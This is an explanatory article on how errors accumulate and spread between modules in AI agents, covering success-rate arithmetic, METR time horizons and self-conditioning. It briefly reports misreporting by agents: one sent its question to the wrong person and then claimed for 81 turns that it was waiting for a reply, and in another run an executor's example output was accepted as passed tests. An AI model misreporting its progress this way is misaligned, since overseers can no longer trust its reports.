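# Error accumulation and erroneous coupling in multi-module AI agents

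## What is a multi-module agent, and when does a module make a solvable task unsolvable?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, it picks an action, runs it and looks at the result before picking the next one. A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold, which some engineers call the harness, is everything developers build around the model so that it can act, including the code that runs its commands, its standing instructions and any store of notes. In a multi-module agent, the scaffold has several parts, or modules, each with its own job, such as writing a plan, keeping a record or reviewing the work.

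Developers add modules to make an agent more likely to succeed, and this often works. Here, a task is solvable if some simpler version of the agent completes it with a useful probability. On some solvable tasks, adding modules makes the agent do worse or fail every time.

### The agent loop

Agents with different modules run much the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.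 Benchmarks usually count one pass through the loop as a step or turn.

A model's context is the text it receives on a given pass. Models keep no record of their own from one call to the next, as Perrier and Bennett (2025) stress in *Position*, so the program has to send the history again each time, and the context grows with every pass. A wrong guess from the second pass is still there on the fortieth unless something removes it. The context's length is also limited. When a Codex conversation exceeds a set size, the program replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues from there.

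### What each module adds

Tool use connects the model to the world: searches, files, commands, other programs. Most agents can do very little without it.

Planning breaks the goal into subgoals. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes agents that list all the subtasks at the start from agents that work out one or two at a time. A fixed list stays close to the original goal, but a single error can make the run fail unless the agent can revise the list. Planning as it goes lets the agent adapt to what it finds, though over a very long run it may drift from what the user asked. Some developers have the model translate the task into a formal language, and a conventional solver then finds the plan.

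Memory stores facts and past experience outside the context and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Reflection has the model criticise its own output or a failed attempt, then try again. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) calls the hoped-for result "adaptive self-healing". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) is less optimistic, and cites evidence that models repair errors pointed out to them more reliably than they find errors on their own.

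Routing sorts incoming requests and sends each to a suitable prompt or model, for instance easy questions to a cheap model. Checking reviews an action or answer before it goes through and, unlike reflection, can block it. The checker can be another model call or ordinary code, such as a test suite.

### Building modules in and joining them up

The easiest way to add a module is to write more instructions into a single prompt. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, built five modules this way, each a labelled block of roughly 260 to 450 characters, and tested all 32 combinations. The planning block, for example, tells the model to identify, before each action, what information is still missing. Adding a block changes only the instructions, which one model still follows in one pass.

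A module can instead be a separate model call with its own prompt. It receives only what the scaffold passes to it, which keeps it focused but can leave it without relevant information. Each call takes time and costs money.

A module can also be a separate agent with its own loop, tools and context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses failures in systems including Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator hands work to a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. Teams like this have problems of their own because the agents have to pass information to each other.

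How the modules connect matters as much as how the developer builds them. In a sequence, each module works on the previous module's output, as when an executor follows a planner's plan. With a shared context, all the modules write into the same text, and the model reads all of it, including any parts that don't concern the current step. In a feedback loop, output returns to the module that produced it, as when a writer revises a draft after a reviewer comments on it. *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes sequences and feedback loops as standard patterns and notes that developers commonly cap the number of iterations to keep an agent from running forever.

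### The case for modules, and an early modular planner

It is reasonable to expect modules to help, partly because each can specialise. According to Anthropic, models generally do better on a complex task when a separate call handles each consideration, and tuning a single prompt for one kind of input can worsen its performance on others. A memory module gives the agent a record that outlasts its context, and a module that checks earlier work may catch a mistake while it is still easy to fix.

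The Modular Agentic Planner, which Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built on GPT-4 in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, is a good historical example of a multi-module agent. Models of the time would plan routes between rooms that were not connected, yet correctly call the same routes invalid when asked about them separately. They had the knowledge but failed to use it while planning, so the designers split planning into six jobs and gave each its own model call. A TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal. An Actor proposes moves, and a Monitor rejects any that break the rules and sends back the reason so the Actor can try again. A Predictor works out the state each accepted move would produce, an Evaluator estimates how far that state is from the goal, and an Orchestrator decides when the agent has reached a goal.

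On the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the planner solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did with a plain request. On a deliberately obscured block-stacking test, it solved 27.4%, against 10.6% for GPT-4 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Mondal and colleagues then removed one module at a time. Without the Monitor, 31% of proposed moves were invalid, compared with none when a different module was removed. This clearly shows that a checker can be useful in a domain where the rules are short and violations are easy to recognise.

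The gains required many extra model calls. The designers left the search through future moves out of the block-stacking test because it took too much computation, and they left task decomposition out of all the route-finding tasks. Even this success for modularity came partly from choosing which modules to use for each task.

### Error accumulation and erroneous coupling

Error accumulation is the drop in an agent's chance of overall success as it chains together more steps that can each fail. If a task takes three steps and each goes right 90% of the time given that the earlier ones did, the agent finishes about 73% of the time. This can happen with only one module. Wang and colleagues retell a run in which an agent built as a single loop had to get a repository's location from a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question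 to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Erroneous coupling is a link between modules through which one module's output makes another perform worse. *SHIELDA* (2025) gives the simplest kind of example, in which a vision module labels a tomato as an apple and the planner then plans for the wrong fruit, though its planning may be sound. Neither module reports an error, because each one's own processing looked normal.

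A module can also do damage when its output is correct. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an agent that queried databases, with several attempts at each question. A fact memory recorded the name of the right table after the first attempt, so the agent didn't need to list the tables again. With that memory alone, it skipped the listing step in 77% of later attempts. With an added reflection module, which wrote a numbered plan beginning with "list all tables", the agent followed the plan and skipped the step only 20% of the time. The facts were right and the advice is sensible in general, but together they wasted turns. The agent solved 58.8% of questions within five attempts with reflection alone and 52.9% with both modules. That is a difference of three questions out of 51, so the drop in accuracy could well be noise, but the change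 in behaviour is far too large to be noise.

Accumulation and coupling often occur in the same run, but an experiment can separate them by changing what one module passes on, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the other module's work changes. *StateWise* (2026) did this with a single memory record. With the rest of the memory and the execution conditions unchanged, corrupting the record impaired task completion and led the agent to take unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm but left the agent without information the task required.

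*Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) puts a similar distinction into mathematics. It treats a plan as a graph, with errors in the nodes (what the agent believes about each state) and errors in the edges (which belief each decision relies on). The errors at step *k* + 1 have an upper bound:

z₍ₖ₊₁₎ ≤ B zₖ + ε

Here *z* collects the two kinds of error, ε is the new error that a step introduces, and B describes how strongly old errors carry forward. Some terms in B carry errors forward within the same kind, while others, the crossing terms, carry them from edges to nodes or from nodes to edges. The product of the two crossing terms at a node measures the coupling there. If either term is zero, errors cannot form a feedback loop at that node. Nodes and edges are not modules, so the analogy is loose, but it shows why a small error can matter more than a large one if it lands where errors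 are amplified more strongly.

### Measuring success over repeated runs

Language models produce their output partly by random sampling, so the same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Its success rate on a task is the share of attempts that it completes in the long run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) explains two measures that build on this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* do. For one task with success rate *p* and independent attempts:

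pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

At *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. Pass@k is the more relevant measure for a programmer who can test ten candidate fixes and needs only one that works, while pass^k is more relevant for a customer-service agent that has to get it right every time.

The choice of measure can hide the harm a module does. If a new module cuts the success rate from 75% to 50%, pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, stays above 99.9%. Pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed, drops from 42% to 12.5%.

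### Two senses of "unsolvable"

That drop in success rate makes the task unsolvable only in a weak sense, because some runs still succeed, though perhaps too few to be useful. In the strict sense, the success rate falls to zero, so pass@k is zero for every *k* and retrying doesn't help.

Adding modules can make a solvable task impossible when the agent has a limited number of turns. For example, a question might require three tool calls: two searches and a call that submits the answer. The agent can take one action per turn, and the run ends after four turns. Without extra modules, the agent has one turn to spare. With a planning module that uses a turn to write a plan and a reflection module that uses a turn to review progress before the agent submits its answer, it needs five. Every run will then fail, however good the plan or the review.

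To see the weak sense in the same example, suppose each tool call works 90% of the time and a failed call only wastes a turn.

| Agent | Turns needed | Turns to spare | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 3 | 1 | 94.8% |
| Tools and planning | 4 | 0 | 72.9% |
| Tools, planning and reflection | 5 | none: one short | 0% |

Adding only the planning module uses up the spare turn, so the agent can't repeat a failed call. Planning then improves the chance of success only if it raises the reliability of each call from 90% to more than about 98%. With both modules, the agent can't finish the task even if every tool call succeeds. Raising the limit to five turns makes the task solvable again, as does letting the agent write its plan in the same turn as its first search. So the combination of modules and budget makes the task impossible, whatever the model's ability. Wang and colleagues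 accordingly include the resource budget in their definition of a task, along with the goal, the conditions that must hold throughout and the permitted actions.

Real experiments also limit the number of steps. Liu allowed four per run and acknowledges that planning and memory might look different in longer tasks. The modules in that study were prompt text and did not each use a turn, so the arithmetic above does not transfer directly. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), an agent that had to put several objects in place succeeded 51.5% of the time with 30 steps, and it often failed because it ran out of steps before placing everything. It succeeded 60.0% of the time with 50 steps and did no better with 100, at 59.4%. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 18 involved an exhausted budget, though a language model labelled the runs and no human has yet checked how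 consistent its labels were.

An action limit that barely affects one agent can stop another from finishing most of its tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, caps each round at 20 actions, and the longest human reference solution takes 18. Claude Opus 5 hit the cap in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%. Doubling the cap raised the Gemini model's pass rate only from 3% to 13%, because the model used many of the extra actions to reread files and repeat commands. An agent that uses up its actions this way can't spare any for a planner module.

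The other strict case is a checker that always rejects the correct answer. If the agent produces the right answer with probability *p* and the checker accepts a right answer with probability *a*, a single round yields a right answer with probability *p* × *a*. When *a* is zero, this product is zero for any *p*, so a better model doesn't help. If the checker accepts the correct answer even occasionally, repeated attempts can succeed. With *p* at 80% and a checker that accepts one correct answer in ten, ten independent rounds give a 57% chance of success, provided the checker also rejects the wrong answers.

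CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, had a checker this bad. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it, partly because the grading code expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic staff fixed the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, though these changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. The grading code was outside the agent, so it could only misreport success. If the same comparison were inside the agent and every answer had to pass it, an agent that rounds to two decimals could never finish.

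Repeated failure is weak evidence that a success rate is truly zero. A hundred failures are compatible with a rate of almost 3%. When a leading model fails all hundred attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task or the grader before the agent. A reference solution, meaning a known answer that passes every check, rules out a fault in the task or grader. To show that the agent itself cannot succeed, counting the turns or reading the checker's rule is more conclusive than another hundred runs.

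## How does the chance of success change as steps are added?

Suppose an agent has to complete *n* steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the task. The chance that it finishes is the chance that the first step goes right, times the chance that the second goes right given that the first did, and so on to the last. If each of these per-step success rates equals *p*, then:

success = pⁿ

If each step has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, an agent will get all the steps of a ten-step task right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

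This product rule assumes that the success rate is the same at every step of every task and that the agent never recovers from an error. Both assumptions are false for most agents, sometimes by a wide margin. Each rate is already conditional on success at the earlier steps, so the rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, although people often describe it as if it did.

### How far a small gain per step goes

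The agent succeeds half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which happens at *n* = ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

When *p* is close to 1, the last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the agent can manage. A one-point gain in *p* adds far more steps when *p* is already high. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

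*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests of short tasks understate progress. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-step task, which requires a per-step success rate of 95.8%. To have the same chance on a 32-step task, it needs a rate of 97.9%, and on a 64-step task, 98.9%. A test that scores single steps would show a gain of 2.1 points and then one of 1.1, so progress would appear to slow even though the feasible task length doubled both times.

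An agent can take far fewer steps when it has to be highly reliable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of success, the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but it can take only ten if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much a new module has to contribute. Suppose the agent with ten steps at 95% gets a planner that runs once at the start and produces a usable plan 95% of the time. To offset its own failures, the planner has to raise the success rate of the other ten steps to about 95.5%. On a three-step task, it would have to raise the rate to 96.6%, because the benefit applies to fewer steps. For a reviewer that runs after every step, the required improvement doesn't depend on the length of the task. If the reviewer spoils 1% of correct steps, the agent's own success rate per step has to rise from 95% to about 96% to compensate. If it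 spoils 5%, the agent has to make no errors of its own to compensate.

### When agents can recover

Let *e* be the chance that an agent on the right course goes wrong at the next step, and *r* the chance that an agent off course gets back at the next step. If xₙ is the probability of being on course after *n* steps, then:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₙ + r(1 − xₙ)

Over time, the probability that the agent is on course settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*), where *e* is the error rate and *r* is the recovery rate. With *e* at 0.05 and *r* at 0.3, an agent that starts on course reaches this level, about 0.86, within ten steps. Without recovery, the probability would be 0.60 after ten steps and 0.006 after 100. Even weak recovery helps a lot on long tasks. With *r* at 0.05, the probability is 0.67 after ten steps and never falls below one half.

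An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error and can reverse it. A coding agent that breaks a test can see the failure and undo the change, but an agent that emails the wrong person can't take the email back. Suppose one error in ten is permanent and the other rates stay as they were. The probability that the agent is on course is then 0.83 after ten steps, 0.56 after 100 and about 0.01 after 1,000. The exponential decline therefore returns, but at a slower rate. On very long tasks, permanent errors determine the outcome, so a developer gains more by preventing them than by reducing small, correctable errors.

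### What an error does to the steps after it

A related problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) proved that if the learner departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

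The square arises because an early mistake can take the learner into situations that the expert never visited and the training data doesn't cover, so the learner may keep making mistakes until the end. The first mistake can come at any of the *T* steps, and each possible starting point can lead to up to *T* wrong steps. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, an agent spends on average 0.53 steps off course in a ten-step task and 1.97 in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. The chance of making at least one error grows much more slowly, from 9.6% to 18%. The product rule gives only that chance, which is enough when success is all or nothing, but the squared growth is a better guide when each further wrong step does more harm.

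A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a remedy. They let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it had reached, and added the answers to the training data, which in effect gave the learner practice at recovering from mistakes. If the learner can recover from any single mistake at a bounded cost, its excess cost then grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

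Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the product rule to language models themselves in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", made for a debate at New York University in March 2023. An autoregressive model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, based on the tokens before it. If each token has probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct.

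LeCun's arithmetic is right, so replies to him have to dispute his assumptions. Few tokens ruin an answer, since a correct answer can take many forms, and a model that has written something false can correct it in the next sentence. The formula doesn't account for this kind of recovery. The error rate can also fall. If developers halve it every few months, the length at which answers become unreliable doubles just as often. Sinha and colleagues derive their formula from the same two simplifying assumptions as LeCun, but drop both in their experiments, on the grounds that accuracy varies over a task and models may correct themselves. LeCun's conclusion still holds for a system whose errors are both frequent and permanent.

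### When some tasks are harder than others

An average per-step success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 100% success rate per step on half its tasks and 90% on the other half. The average is 95%, as before, but the agent completes ten steps 67% of the time, compared with 60% if the rate were 95% on every task. Over fifty steps the gap widens to 50% against 8%, because the agent always completes the easier half of its tasks.

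Differences between the steps of a single task have the opposite effect. Nine steps at 100% and one at 50% also average 95%, yet the agent finishes only half the time. If some tasks are harder than others, it makes sense to route the hard ones to a stronger model or a more elaborate scaffold. But if one step is the weak point, adding a module for the other nine raises costs without raising the success rate.

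A mix of easy and hard tasks also makes an agent look as if it becomes more reliable as it goes. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. In the half-and-half example, 5% of runs fail at the first step. By the end of the tenth, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so about three-quarters of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and only 2.6% of the survivors fail at the eleventh step. The hazard rate has nearly halved, even though the agent's chance of failing at the next step has not fallen on any individual task.

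### Does an agent have a half-life?

The most widely used data on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives agents a large set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

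METR also excludes tasks that someone could trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another problem. This is much closer to the chain of dependent steps in the product rule.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number could describe each agent's performance on these tasks. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

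If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter rather than a third. Ord judged that close enough given the noise. The natural explanation, which also underlies the product rule, is that long tasks contain more subtasks, failing any subtask fails the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering.

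Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting failed subtasks, or that averaging people of different ability had produced the pattern.

The 2025 essay compared the curves informally and called for a proper statistical test. Gus Hamilton carried one out in January 2026, using the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change with time. In terms of the 50% horizon T₅₀, the chance of succeeding at a task of length *t* is:

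success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. Below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, and above 1 it rises. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have proved little. But *k* came out significantly below 1 for every model, and that persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. The agents' values cluster around 0.6, and the human value is about 0.37. Putting these into the formula shows how much they matter:

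| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last human figure agrees with the success rate above 20% at twelve hours, which the half-life model could not explain. For agents, the revision implies higher success rates on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks than the half-life model did. On tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, an agent fails about one time in six, while the half-life model predicted one in fifteen.

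Newer models have improved through a lower hazard rate at every task length, with little change in *k*. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to break this pattern because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average, as a lower *k* would produce. Instead, its estimated *k* was similar to other agents', and its overall hazard level was similar to humans'. Ord found this puzzling and suspects noise, since there is little data on any one model.

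The choice of curve matters most for work that requires high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant hazard rate and about two minutes under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon around twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull, which he considers more plausible a priori, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR does not publish them, and estimating them would require many more very short tasks, a few of which could distort the result if they were broken.

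### What a declining hazard rate may reflect

Agents may well recover from errors, and may get better at a task as they learn how the system behaves. Or the hardest part may come early, since an agent must understand the request to succeed and the remaining work may be mostly routine. In either case, the agent really is less likely to fail late in a task than early.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve without any such change. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay, and METR's results suggest that the effect is large. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a true success rate of 50%, all six runs would have the same result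 on only about 3% of tasks. Success at that length therefore depends far more on which task the agent gets than on random variation between runs.

The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between two and thirty minutes, so extending a horizon from three minutes to thirty is much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Longer tasks in that range carry almost no extra risk of failure, which could appear as a falling hazard rate when a simple curve is fitted.

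These estimates all compare different tasks of different lengths. None compares an agent's failures in the first hour of a long task with those in the tenth. The evidence supports a hazard rate that is lower for longer tasks, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title of Ord's second paper, that the rate declines as a task goes on. Testing the stronger claim requires a task whose steps are all equally hard.

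### Errors counted step by step

Sinha and colleagues built such a task. To separate mistakes in carrying out a plan from bad planning and missing knowledge, they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of these words, given one per turn. On each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

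The first experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. Under the product rule, that implies a success rate of at most about 95.5% per turn, which is lower than its first-turn accuracy would suggest. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models could already do a single step.

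The steps are easy in isolation, so testing each one separately would have missed the decline in accuracy. The models stayed nearly perfect throughout when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. When they received the numbers directly but had to keep a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it was worse still when they had to both look up the numbers and keep the total.

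Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake does not automatically make later turns wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes, the growing length of the context and the model's own mistakes within it. To tell them apart, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

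Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues named self-conditioning. They suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose.

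Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a run, because until then the context has no mistakes for the model to continue. It therefore lowers the chance of success only on tasks that the agent can still complete after an error. In the recovery model, an error that stays in the context raises the error rate *e* and probably lowers the recovery rate *r*. One module's errors could have the same effect on other modules that share its context.

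### Reasoning before answering, and other remedies

Some models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which developers call thinking. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct results, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The program also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more or less afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

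Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have this effect. Gemma3 models prompted this way still got worse as errors in the history increased. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning for every earlier turn, and a model may react to text that doesn't resemble its own.

Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when old turns were deleted from its context, and the shorter the window of recent turns, the better it did. But in this task, the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent that has to remember a user's instruction from forty turns ago would lose it if old turns were deleted.

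A prompt that told the model to recheck its previous total before each new addition helped Gemma3 models at first, but then made them collapse sooner because the checks filled up the context. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. These results show the reviewer problem from the product rule in real models, since a check at every step is another step that can fail and uses up space that the task needs. A majority vote over several answers brought only a marginal gain.

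Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Newer models have since replaced these, but GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's pessimism. If the model never corrected itself, that result would require a fatal error no more than about once in 9,750 steps. A written step usually takes several tokens, so the error rate per token would have to be even lower.

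Adding numbers is very different from an agent's usual work, where there may be several good plans and the difficulty of each action depends on earlier ones. To get some indication of whether self-conditioning occurs in that work, Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They found a similar pattern of repeated mistakes in roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33% on WebShop (shopping tasks) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These figures come from judgements about what went wrong, without controlling the agent's history. An agent can also repeat a mistake because it has found no better action, so the percentages are best read as the share of failures in which self-conditioning might have played a part.

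The finding that accuracy falls during a run doesn't contradict the finding that the hazard rate declines with task length, because the measurements are too different. Sinha and colleagues held difficulty constant, mostly used models that couldn't reason before answering, and kept scoring after the first error. METR's tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and its agents can run their code and see what breaks. An agent could easily become less accurate over each long run while the hazard rate across a whole set of tasks declines with task length.

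### How long are the horizons now?

METR's time horizons have grown quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5 that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with an original estimate of seven months.

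If a working week is 40 hours and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of failure per minute of human work has fallen from about 1.2% to 0.03% in under two years. This conversion is rough, because the tasks have changed over that time and the assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. But it shows how an agent can still fail half of its longest tasks after its failure rate per minute has fallen fortyfold.

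The speed of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its suite at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A large part of the difficulty is knowing how long the tasks take humans. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most human times in November's suite are estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how such uncertainty affects the results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

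If *k* stays the same, the 50% and 80% horizons should grow at the same rate, but there are hints that they no longer do. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster doubling, pointed out that Opus 4.6 was far above the trend at 50% and roughly on it at 80%. If the difference is real, agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easier ones. It could just as well be measurement noise, as some METR staff suspect.

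Horizons on ordinary work are far shorter. Faisal reports that Ramez Naam, an author and investor, analyzed internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check, so an agent can often tell when it has gone wrong. Much office work provides no such signal, and an agent has little chance of recovering from errors it can't detect.

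## How does one module's error spoil the work of another?

In a multi-module agent, the module that has to detect an error is often not the one that made it, and it can check only the input it receives. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguished between outputs that break the expected format and outputs that look right but are logically wrong. A badly formatted output usually causes a visible failure as soon as another program tries to read it, but a well-formed output that is wrong can pass through every later module without causing one.

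### How errors pass between modules

In the simplest case, one module accepts another's wrong output as fact. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a run of HyperAgent, a bug-fixing system in which a Planner directs several other agents. The Executor, whose job is to run tests, produced some output and remarked that it was "just an example". The Planner replied, "Thank you for running the test and providing the results", and took the tests as passed. The Planner could have caught this error because the remark was in the message. Without the remark, the output would have looked like test results, and the Planner would have needed a log from the test program itself to detect the error.

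Information can also get lost when one module hands over to another. In a run from the same collection, an agent in charge of a phone app had the username format required for login but didn't pass it on to its supervisor. The supervisor repeatedly tried to log in without asking what was wrong. It couldn't have worked out the format from what it had received, but the failed logins were a clear sign that something was missing. HyperAgent's Planner had no such sign when the Navigator, which searches the code, found a possible fix for a bug but sent only the code it had found. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats will prevent such failures, because these agents could already read each other's messages, but the sender failed to work out what information the recipient needed.

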